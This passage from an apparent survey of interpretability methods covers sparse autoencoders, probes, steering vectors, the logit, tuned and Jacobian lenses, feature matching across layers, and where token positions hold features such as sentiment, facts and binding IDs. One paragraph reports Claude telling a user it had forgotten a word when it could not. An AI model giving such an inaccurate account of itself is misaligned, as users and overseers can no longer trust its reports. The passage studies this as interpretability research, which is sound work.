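In a few case studies on Claude, Templeton and colleagues made steering vectors by subtracting activations on negative examples from activations on positive ones, using the same handful of examples that had led them to an SAE latent. They couldn't interpret the vectors from the texts that scored highest along them, and most of the vectors failed to steer Claude as intended, even where the latent succeeded. The small number of examples favours the SAE in this comparison, because researchers usually average steering vectors over far more, such as the hundreds of pairs that Rimsky and colleagues used.

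The result of a classification comparison can depend on how the study combines token positions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared classifiers that use SAE latents with ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE classifier can use each latent's highest value over all tokens, while an ordinary probe at the last token uses only that token's activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the apparent advantage of pooled latents shrank when the comparison included probes that also combine activations from many positions, using learned attention weights. According to the survey, pooling should not be used to explain every disagreement between studies, because they also differ in their classifiers and in how they select latents.

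A similar dispute arose over steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling models, found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled data to select and describe the latents, SAEs came close to the performance of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that served as the reference.

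This shows that the dictionaries contained good steering vectors that the original selection had missed. But using labelled data to choose among thousands of latents gives up much of the advantage of a method without labels. That advantage is clearer when nobody knows in advance what to look for. In one test, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it can't do this. One of the latents active just before the answer was for internal conflict, a concept they might not have thought to probe for. When they set this latent to twice its maximum value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

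## Comparing layers: whether a feature stays the same direction through the network

A probe, a steering vector and a sparse autoencoder are each specific to one layer. Suppose researchers train one sparse autoencoder after layer 10 and another after layer 20, and each has a latent that is active on French text. The two latents may reflect a single representation of French that the model carries from one layer to the other, or two different representations with the same label.

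The two vectors can be meaningfully compared because all layers of a transformer write to the stream in the same coordinates. It is less clear what the comparison should establish, because "the same feature" can mean that both layers use the same vector, that the two latents are active on the same texts, or that changing either one has the same effect on the model's output. Each of these can be true without the others.

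### What later layers can do to a vector

Let $r^{10}$ be the difference that French makes to the activation after layer 10, with everything else about the text held constant. After layer 20, the difference is

$$r^{20} = r^{10} + \sum_{\text{sublayers in layers 11–20}} (\text{output for French} - \text{output for English})$$

If the sublayers in between write the same thing for both languages, every term in the sum is zero and the vector arrives unchanged. Otherwise the result depends on what they add. With $r^{10} = (3, 4)$, some possibilities are:

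| Added for French text | $r^{20}$ | Cosine with $r^{10}$ | Reading along $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $(3, 4)$ | 1 | 5 |
| $(3, 4)$ | $(6, 8)$ | 1 | 10 |
| $(-4, 3)$ | $(-1, 7)$ | 0.71 | 5 |
| $(2, -4)$ | $(5, 0)$ | 0.6 | 3 |
| $(-3, -4)$ | $(0, 0)$ | undefined | 0 |

Suppose the French vector at layer 10 is $(3, 4)$. Adding the perpendicular vector $(-4, 3)$ turns it by 45 degrees, but a probe from layer 10 still returns 5, because the original vector is still part of the sum and the added vector doesn't affect the probe. An attention head that reads French along one direction and writes it along another can have this effect without erasing anything. Adding $(2, -4)$ to the original instead also turns it, but reduces the old probe's output from 5 to 3. A new probe trained at layer 20 could find French in either case. A low cosine between layers is therefore not evidence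 that the model has discarded the earlier vector.

### Why an unchanged vector has less influence later

A vector that reaches a later layer unchanged may still have a different effect there, because each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream. If the stream's norm has grown by then, the vector makes up a smaller share of that copy.

*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured this growth in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The length of the residual stream grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which multiplies it by $1.045^{36}$, or about 4.9. If the stream has length 50 at layer 5, a vector of length 5 is 10% as long as the stream. By layer 41 the stream has a length of about 244, and the same vector is about 2% as long. To stay at 10%, the vector would also have to grow by about 4.5% per layer.

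Heimersheim and Turner suggest that models do this because normalisation makes it hard to delete old information but easy to overshadow it. To delete $v$, a sublayer has to write $-v$, but the normalised copy it reads doesn't preserve the length of $v$. For example, the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ have the same normalised copy, so the sublayer writes the same output for both. If that output is $(-3, -4)$, it deletes the first activation but only halves the second. The growth curve looks quite different at the marker that starts a text, which fits this explanation. The marker can't attend to anything else, so its activations are the same every time and the model could learn their lengths.

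The growth seems to come partly from the weights. The matrices of GPT-2 XL's attention heads grow from layer to layer at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors of a fixed length into the MLPs, the outputs also grew exponentially between layers 30 and 43. They could not fully trace the mechanism, since none of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate.

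They also found that the sublayers' outputs are too short to explain the stream's growth if those outputs are perpendicular to it. A perpendicular output would have to be about 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, while a parallel one would need to be only 4.5% as long. The outputs must therefore point partly along the existing stream. Some of this alignment could be amplification of existing features, and some could be a component that all texts share.

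The rate varies by model. The stream grew faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small and shrank in some of the models from the research group EleutherAI.

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream also show strong continuity across layers. But this describes the activation as a whole, and a feature that accounts for 2% of the activation's length could change direction completely without disturbing that continuity much.

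### Three lenses for reading a middle layer

After the last layer, the unembedding gives every token a score. Several methods apply it to an earlier activation $h$, which requires an assumption about how vectors at layer $l$ relate to final ones. The score that each method gives to token $v$ is:

| Method | Score for token $v$ |
|---|---|
| logit lens | $c_v \cdot N(h)$ |
| tuned lens | $c_v \cdot N(A_l h + b_l)$ |
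| Jacobian lens | $c_v \cdot N(J_l h)$ |

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer already uses the same vectors as the last layer. The tuned lens instead fits a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer, so that the scores match the model's final predictions as closely as possible.

The Jacobian lens also has a matrix for each layer, but calculates it from the model's derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it as

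$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_j^L}{\partial x_i^l}\right], \qquad j \ge i$$

The fraction is a matrix with d_model rows and columns. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector at position $j$ changes with one coordinate of the vector at position $i$ and layer $l$. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions $i$, positions $j \ge i$, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. In most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, they took the derivative of the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because the last layer sometimes added noise.

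The average matters because a direction's effect depends on the text. In a text about restaurants, a step along the French direction might raise the scores of "French" and "wine". In a text about a driving test, the same step might still raise the score of "French" but lower the score of "wine". The average keeps the effect on "French", which both texts share.

A toy example shows how this differs from the logit lens. Let French have the vector $(3, 4)$ at layer 10, and suppose that the later layers turn it into $(5, 0)$. They turn an unrelated vector, $(4, -3)$, into $(0, -5)$. The matrix that does both is

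$$J_{10} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the unembedding vector of "French" be $(1, 0)$, and ignore normalisation. The logit lens scores the French vector 3 and the unrelated vector 4, so it wrongly ranks the unrelated vector higher. The Jacobian lens scores them 5 and 0, respectively.

The Jacobian lens is also limited because it multiplies the whole activation by the derivative $J_l$, as if the rest of the network were linear. A derivative describes only small changes, so we need experiments to tell whether the result is useful.

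Gurnee and colleagues tested this with six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars" and finally "red", the answer. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through. Across all six sets, the Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate word higher than the other two lenses did, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets. It beat both even when the researchers averaged over just ten prompts.

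The tuned lens was by far the best at predicting the model's next token at every layer, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. The tuned lens can predict well without using much information from the activation. In the first third of the network, its matrix was almost the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset $b_l$, which is the same for every text.

The Jacobian lens also did better in intervention experiments. At layer $l$, it assigns each token $v$ the vector $J_l^\top c_v$, whose dot product with $h$ is the token's score before normalisation. On prompts that require several steps of reasoning, ablating these vectors changed the model's predictions about twice as much as ablating the corresponding vectors of the other lenses.

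Swapping the readings for two concepts can redirect the model's reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet answers "8". When the researchers swapped the readings for "spider" and "ant", it answered "6". Swaps like this succeeded on 70% of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5. By the usual definitions, $J_l^\top c_v$ is a probe vector, since it comes from how later layers respond to the activation. The swaps show that it also works reasonably well as a representation vector.

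### What the Jacobian lens shows at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into three ranges, with boundaries at about 38% and 92% of its depth. In the first range, the lens mostly shows noise. In the middle range, it shows words related to what the model is computing, and these words often stay near the top of its ranking for several tokens. In the last few layers, it shows the token the model is about to produce.

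An arithmetic example shows the progression within the middle range. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 did so after about another 8% of the network's depth, and 49 only in the final layers. A probe for "the number the model is working with" would therefore find different numbers at the same token position in different layers.

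The division into three ranges is partly based on a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, the researchers computed the similarities between all pairs of token vectors, then compared these lists of similarities across layers. The lists were alike within each range and differed between ranges. CKA can't show whether the vectors are the same across layers, because rotating them all together leaves every similarity unchanged.

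The cosines between the lenses suggest that the vectors turn. The logit lens uses a token's unembedding vector $c_v$ at every layer. The average cosine between $c_v$ and the Jacobian lens's vector for the same token rises from near 0 at 38% of the depth to about 0.7 at 58%, and approaches 1 at the end. Cosines of 0 and 0.7 correspond to angles of 90 and about 45 degrees, so a typical token's Jacobian lens vector must turn by at least roughly 45 degrees over a fifth of the network, even though CKA places both layers in the same range.

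This measures a change in how the rest of the network responds to a direction, which is a property of probe vectors. A representation vector could keep the same direction while that response changes.

The early layers may be noisy because they don't yet represent the relevant words, or because the average derivative over so many later layers is too crude to find them. To look for a real change without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. They then measured where the resulting activation lay between those for the two pure names. In early layers, its position followed the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, it was close to one country or the other, and switched abruptly as the proportions changed. This suggests that the boundary is real, but the early layers could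 still contain something the lens misses.

The MLPs in the middle layers also respond strongly to these directions. Their output is up to about ten times as long for a vector from the Jacobian lens as for a random direction. In the early layers, the two outputs are about the same length. This is evidence that the MLPs read these directions, but not that they amplify them, because a long output need not point in the same direction as the input.

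### Why the J-space is not a subspace

Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space component" to mean the part of an activation that the lens's vectors can explain. Despite its name, the J-space is not a lower-dimensional subspace like the 64-dimensional one that an attention head writes to.

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so the vectors of the Jacobian lens usually span the whole stream. With no limit on how many vectors are used, weighted sums of them could reproduce every activation exactly, in many ways. The J-space therefore contains only weighted sums of at most $k$ of the vectors, with no negative weights. The researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less.

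For example, in three dimensions let the vectors for "spider", "web" and "legs" be $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, and let $k$ be 2. Then $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ are in the J-space, but their sum, $(1, 2, 1)$, is not, because it needs all three vectors. $(-1, 0, 0)$ is not in the J-space either, although $(1, 0, 0)$ is. The J-space is therefore not a subspace, which would contain the sum of any two of its points and every multiple of each one. It consists of three flat wedges, one for each pair of words, and has no volume although the vectors span all three dimensions. In a real model, it is a union of a huge number of such wedges, or cones, each with up to $k$ dimensions.

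As a result, no fixed projection can extract the J-space component from every activation. For each activation, an algorithm has to search for the combination of a few vectors that comes closest to it.

The researchers chose the limit of 25 by comparing the lens's vectors with random ones. In the middle range, adding vectors beyond about the first 25 typically improved the reconstruction no more than adding random vectors did. With 25 vectors, the combination explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random vectors explained.

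This small component can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues took the average activation for prompts like "Tell me about {concept}", subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component contained only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked Sonnet to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space component for its choice with that for another item brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same length, did so in only 5%. Most of a difference in means may therefore have little to do with a particular effect.

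The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can't fully label a concept whose word spans several tokens. "Photosynthesis", for instance, appears as the fragment "phot".

### Matching dictionary entries from layer to layer

SAE latents have no labels that carry over from one layer to another, so researchers have to match them. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, did this for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using public dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each and some they trained themselves.

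One way to trace a feature through a layer is to take a latent from the residual stream after that layer and search each of three other dictionaries for the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity to the latent's own. One dictionary describes the stream before the layer, and the other two describe what the layer's attention and MLP sublayers write. A good match only in the earlier stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on. If a sublayer's dictionary also has a good match, the sublayer probably strengthened or modified the feature. If only a sublayer's dictionary has one, the feature is probably new. Some latents have no good match in any of the three. The threshold for a good match differs between layers.

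Good matches are unlikely to arise by chance. The stream has 2,304 coordinates, so two random vectors typically have a cosine of 0.02, and the best of 16,000 random candidates would reach only about 0.08.

To check the matches against the model's behaviour, Laptev and colleagues ran Gemma on general web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, and recorded which of the matched latents were active together. In the first six layers, many latents had either no active match or a match only in the earlier stream. From layers 6 to 15 the pattern was fairly stable. From layer 16 on, more and more latents had a match only in the earlier stream, and after layer 18 fewer seemed to come from the MLP alone. Later layers apparently introduce fewer new features and pass on more old ones. This agrees with an earlier study by Balagansky and co-authors, which paired the latents of different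 layers one-to-one and found that most changed relatively little across layers.

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the matches were causal by removing a matched latent's vector from the activation and checking whether the later latent switched off. Removing the best match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the top five. Part of this effect is automatic, because if a later latent reads almost the same direction, deleting that direction from the stream lowers the latent's value unless the layer in between restores it. The test therefore confirms that the layer mostly carries the vector along, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the two latents for the same purpose.

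Steering gives some evidence about what matched latents do. The researchers collected latents related to physics, traced their matches through the layers, and suppressed them while Gemma continued the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". For the same loss of coherence, suppressing matched latents in many layers removed the topic more effectively than suppressing only the initial latents. This suppression test used one topic and one prompt. Amplifying latents in many layers usually made the topics stronger but often made the text less coherent.

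Matching by cosine is also harder across distant layers. Laptev and colleagues therefore match features between consecutive layers and join the matches into a chain. But the two ends of a chain can point in very different directions. Suppose a vector turns by 10 degrees at each layer, so the cosine between neighbouring layers is 0.985. After nine layers, the vector is perpendicular to its starting direction if all the turns are in the same plane, but still has a cosine of 0.87 with it if each turn is toward a new orthogonal direction. The cosines between neighbouring layers are the same in both cases, so the cosine between the ends of the chain is worth reporting too.

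The dictionaries are another source of error. SAEs trained with different random seeds share only some of their latents, so a latent may lack a match at the next layer because of how the dictionaries divided up the activations rather than because of a change in the model. Comparing the match rate between layers with the rate between two dictionaries for the same layer would help separate these two causes. Some other studies correlate the latents' values on many texts instead. This avoids relying on the vectors, but it needs much more data and defines "the same feature" differently.

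### Dictionaries that cover several layers

Some researchers avoid matching altogether by training one dictionary on several layers. This requires deciding in advance what makes a feature the same.

Lawson and co-authors' multi-layer SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on activations from every layer of the residual stream. Each latent uses the same encoder and decoder vectors at every layer, so it can represent a feature across layers only if the feature's vector stays nearly the same. If the French vector is $(3, 4)$ at every layer, one latent is enough. If it is $(3, 4)$ at layer 10 and $(5, 0)$ at layer 20, the SAE needs two latents, just as it would for two unrelated features.

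A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic in 2024, has separate vectors for each layer but only one value per latent:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l e_i^l \cdot h^l + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat h^l = b^l_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^l$$

Here $h^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and one token position. The encoder combines evidence from all layers into a single value $f_i$, and the decoder uses that value at every layer. One latent with $d^{10} = (3, 4)$ and $d^{20} = (5, 0)$ can represent French at both layers, in different directions. A latent can also be absent from a layer if its decoder vector there is zero.

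A crosscoder treats features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if their vectors are completely different. It can therefore follow a feature whose direction rotates between layers, but it can also merge features that should be separate. Suppose that layer 10 detects French spelling and layer 20 prepares a reply in French. If the two always occur together in the training texts, one latent fits both perfectly. A crosscoder can also fail to match features that share a direction. If a direction is active on all French text at layer 10 but only on French poetry at layer 20, no single activation value fits both layers, although the vector may be the same.

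Neither method tests whether features keep the same vectors across layers, because each has an answer built into its design. One can still learn something from the trained result, such as how much a crosscoder's decoder vectors change direction from one layer to the next.

### Why the middle layers often work best

The mathematical arguments for linear representations concern the final layer, but as Lee and colleagues point out, experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. They cite a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which both probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. For sentiment and toxicity, the results also peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Tan and colleagues also chose layers near the middle for steering.

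Some of the other examples show only that the last layer isn't needed, not that it is worse. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and dates improved until about halfway through the network and then levelled off. In Othello-GPT, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" did best only one layer before the end.

The proofs are consistent with the experiments because they describe conditions that favour linear structure at the last layer, without implying that other layers have less of it. The puzzle Lee and colleagues raise is why features become linear in earlier layers and sometimes become less linear in later ones.

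The decline is easier to explain, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the last few layers mainly represent the next token. A review's sentiment affects which word comes next, but once the model has computed its prediction, it no longer needs a separate representation of the sentiment at that position. The sentiment vector may still be in the stream, but so are large new vectors for possible next words, some of which will overlap with it and interfere with the probe. A probe can correct for a signal that has become weak relative to the rest of the stream, but not for unpredictable interference.

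The theory and the experiments also concern different features. The proofs are about concepts that distinguish one next token from another, like "king" from "queen", while the experiments mostly measure properties of a whole text or of the model's behaviour over many tokens. If the feature is the next token itself, the last layer does work best, and the Jacobian lens's accuracy at predicting that token rises sharply in the final layers. In Lee and colleagues' terms, the best layer depends on the feature $f$, so there may be no single best layer to explain.

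Steering also works better in the middle of the network than at the end because later attention heads and MLPs can combine the vector with the context. Without normalisation, adding $v$ after the last layer changes the score of token $t$ by $c_t \cdot v$, whatever the text is about. That can make the word "happy" more likely everywhere, but can't select cheerful words that suit the sentence. A vector added too early may reach layers that don't yet respond to it, or other sublayers may change it before it reaches those that do. Norm growth also matters, because a steering vector of fixed length is a smaller part of the stream at a late layer. Studies that use the same length at every layer will therefore underestimate how well steering works at late layers.

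None of this explains why the middle layers use directions. Skean and co-authors used information theory, geometry and tests of stability to explain why intermediate activations are often better general-purpose embeddings than final ones. Lee and colleagues accept this as a partial explanation, but note that it doesn't explain why the representations are linear. Another suggestion, which they call speculative, is that networks favor information that takes little computation to retrieve. Reading a direction takes little computation, as Elhage and colleagues argued, and this may matter most in the middle of the network, where many components could read a feature. MLPs respond strongly to the Jacobian lens's vectors in the middle range, which fits this idea but doesn't show that ease of retrieval caused the features to become linear.

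### Same vector, same inputs or same causal role

Requiring a feature to have the same vector at both layers is the strictest of the three accounts and the easiest to check. When the vectors match, researchers have some reason to expect a probe or steering vector from one layer to work at the other. But a match doesn't guarantee the same meaning, because a later layer can reuse a direction for something else after a neuron has cancelled what was there. This account also misses a feature that keeps its meaning but changes direction.

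Identifying a feature by the inputs that activate it lets us call it the same feature even if its direction changes between layers, but it ignores what the vector does. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows that a direction can change substantially while still separating the same inputs, though it compares two versions of a model rather than two layers. Nabi trained probes to separate reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, before and after reinforcement learning. The probes had an AUROC of 1.00 both times, but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only about 0.45. With 1,024 coordinates, this is far above chance, so the new direction was still related to the old one. The distinction was easy to detect, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.99. A perfect score at two layers, or in two models, is therefore weak evidence that they represent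 the same thing.

Defining identity by causal role comes closest to what most researchers want to know. The Jacobian lens does this by assigning vectors at different layers to the same word if they have the same average effect on that word's score. But an average can hide differences between tasks. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that suggest a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked Claude to name either the country or a different one. To name France, Claude needed the lens's "France" vector from the later part of the middle layers. It didn't need the early "France" vector for this, but did need it to avoid saying France when asked for another country.

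Even within one layer, a model can use different directions to name a language and to write in it. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens's readings for "Spanish" and "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The part of the model that writes Spanish must get the language from somewhere else in the activations. A French direction may therefore pass every test of naming the language and still have no effect on which language the model writes, so both effects have to be tested.

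## Comparing token positions: which token's vector holds the feature

Within a layer, researchers must also choose which token's vector to read or change. The same weights process every position, so researchers can easily train a probe at one token and apply it at another, but it may not detect the same property there.

### Three meanings of "French" at one position

The vector at each position combines information about the current token with information from earlier tokens, and the model uses it to predict the next token. The vector can therefore represent the token itself, the text so far and the coming output.

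The French sentence "En anglais, fromage se dit cheese et pain se dit bread" explains that the English for "fromage" is "cheese" and the English for "pain" is "bread". If each word is one token, three of its positions separate the three meanings:

| Position | This token is French | The text so far is French | The next token will be French |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fromage" | yes | yes | yes ("se") |
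| first "dit" | yes | yes | no ("cheese") |
| "cheese" | no | yes | yes ("et") |

In an ordinary French passage, the answer is "yes" in all three columns at almost every token, so a probe trained on French and English passages could detect any of the three properties and still score almost perfectly. Testing it at "dit" and "cheese" would show which one it had learned. The difference also matters for steering. Adding a vector for "the next token will be French" might change one word, while adding one for "the text so far is French" might change the language of the whole continuation.

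A vector may also contain information that the model needs only at later positions. The meaning of "fromage" hardly matters for predicting "se", but the model needs it two tokens later to predict "cheese".

### Facts at the end of a name

In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the vectors at "Space" can't depend on the full name, because the next word could still be "Station". A model can't look up facts about the tower until the last token of its name.

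Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested where GPT-2 XL does this, using 1,000 factual statements. They ran the model on each statement normally, then again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which made the correct answer (such as "Seattle") less likely. In each further run, they kept the noise but restored one vector in the grid to its value from the normal run. The more the probability of the correct answer recovered, the more the answer depended on information at that location.

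The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring late-layer vectors at the last token of the prompt also helped, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

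The restored vector might contain only the identity of the tower, which later layers would use to find the city. To check, Meng and colleagues restored the vector while keeping that position's MLP outputs at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, but vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs, apparently because the MLPs had already added what the answer required. The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts at the end of the name and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J. It also reports that attention in the earliest layers has a strong effect at the subject's last token, where it probably combines the tokens of the name.

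Meng and colleagues also supported their conclusion by editing the weights of a single middle-layer MLP, for example to make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test with 10,000 records, 99.8% of the edits succeeded. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) disputes that this evidence supports their conclusion, because it finds differences between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works. An edit made in one place can override a fact that the model stores in another. Tracing MLPs also usually involves restoring several adjacent layers at once, often five or ten, so it can't single out one layer. These objections mainly concern the layer, so they do little to weaken the evidence that the end of the name is an important position.

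### Sentiment at commas and full stops

The overall sentiment of a film review doesn't have to be in any single word. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied where GPT-2 small and two Pythia models represent this sentiment. They used 85 adjectives and eight verbs to generate short reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", and saved the activations at the adjective.

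They looked for a sentiment direction in five ways: difference in means, logistic regression, DAS and two methods that used no labels. The first of these two took the direction along which the activations varied most, and the second sorted the activations into two clusters and took the direction between their centres. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction.

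The reading at a word can change across layers as the model incorporates context. In "Don't doubt it", "doubt" is negative by itself but positive in context. Tigges and colleagues compared the readings at the negated word after the first and tenth layers for 27 such examples. The reading flipped in 78 to 100% of them, depending on how the direction was found.

They also swapped the readings between positive and negative texts in Pythia-1.4B. The DAS direction reversed the model's preference in all the artificial reviews held out from its training, and in 53.5% of pairs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews. The difference in means reversed it in 82% of the artificial reviews and 17% of the Treebank pairs, and a random direction almost never did.

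To find out which positions matter, the researchers used stories about two people. One story says "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", then says in a similar sentence that Mary loves them. It ends with an invitation to a gala and the unfinished sentence "John feels very". In Pythia-2.8B, the attention heads that helped produce the next word, "nervous" or "excited", put most of their weight on the comma after "parties", although a comma has no sentiment of its own.

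Tigges and colleagues then replaced the attention values at chosen positions with values from a story with the opposite preferences, while keeping the attention weights fixed. Replacing the whole phrase reduced the score difference between "excited" and "nervous" by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas by 37%. In versions with full stops, the effect of the full stops was 0.29 times that of the words before them. Adding 22 irrelevant tokens after each preference raised this ratio to 1.15. The model apparently relies more on the summary as the original words get further away.

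They repeated the test on real reviews with at least one comma that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%:

| Intervention | Fall in accuracy | Fall in score difference |
|---|---|---|
| ablate the sentiment direction at every token | 38 points | 71% |
| ablate the sentiment direction at commas only | 18 points | 18% |
| replace each comma's whole activation with the average for commas | 19 points | 17% |
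| ablate random directions at every token | under 1 point | under 1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model could lose 50 points. Ablating the direction everywhere removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and ablating it only at commas removed 36%. Nearly half of the direction's effect on accuracy therefore passed through commas, but only about a quarter of its effect on the score difference did. The test used only reviews with commas, which makes commas look more important than they would in an average review.

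Replacing the whole activation at the commas did about as much damage as removing only the sentiment direction there, so most of what the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that direction. The direction came from adjectives but also worked at commas, so the model must use similar vectors for "this word is positive" and "the text so far is positive". The truth direction in Llama-2 also appeared at punctuation, at the full stop after a statement.

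### Correctness at the answer

A model often keeps writing after answering a question, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Many studies of correctness probe the last token of such a response. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared this with probing the exact answer, here "Hartford". They defined exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, and used another language model to find them.

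They trained linear probes on four models and ten datasets, choosing the best layer for each position on validation data. These are the AUROCs for two of the models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), sentences that test gender bias (Winobias) and mathematics:

| Token | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, Winobias | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, Winobias | Llama 3 8B, maths |
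|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| last of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| last of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

If the model samples its answers at random, the probe at the end of the question can estimate how likely the model is to answer this kind of question correctly, but it can't detect which answer the model will give. The signal weakened as the response began, peaked at the answer and rose again somewhat towards the end.

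A probe at "Hartford" can also read which answer the model gave. The probe could learn to recognise answers that are usually wrong in the training data, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean the model has checked its answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also examines the corresponding tokens in the question, such as the subject "South Carolina" and the property "capital".

### Which property belongs to which person

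Suppose a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, a model has to connect him with Thailand rather than France. This is called the binding problem. A direction for "France" can't solve it, since the reading at "France" could be the same whoever lives there. Adding up the vectors for all the people and countries doesn't help either, because the sum is the same for both pairings:

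$$r_{\text{Alice}} + r_{\text{France}} + r_{\text{Bob}} + r_{\text{Thailand}} = r_{\text{Alice}} + r_{\text{Thailand}} + r_{\text{Bob}} + r_{\text{France}}$$

A model could have a separate direction for each pair of name and country, such as "Alice lives in France", but 1,000 names and 200 countries would require 200,000 directions for this one relation.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models attach matching labels instead, which they call binding IDs. The activation at the $k$-th name $e$ or the $k$-th country $a$ is then roughly

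$$h_{\text{name}} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad h_{\text{country}} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

To find Bob's country, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's. The labels don't depend on the name or country they are attached to.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B. They averaged the difference between the activations at the second and first country over 500 samples, which estimates $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ if the count starts at zero. Adding this vector at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap their labels. They did the same for names, and measured how often the model still gave the original answers:

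| Labels swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries | 0% | 3% |
| names | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels exchanged the answers, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels also transfer between tasks. With three people and three countries, the model answered 88% of questions correctly when the researchers removed the labels and restored them using vectors from the same task. Accuracy was 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes and 31% with random vectors, about the same as guessing. A binding ID therefore links a token to another with a matching ID, without describing France or Bob, so the vector at "Thailand" alone can't reveal who lives there.

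Longer lists need more than one kind of label. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three ways for a model to find an answer. They used pairs of texts like these:

| | List | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| source | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

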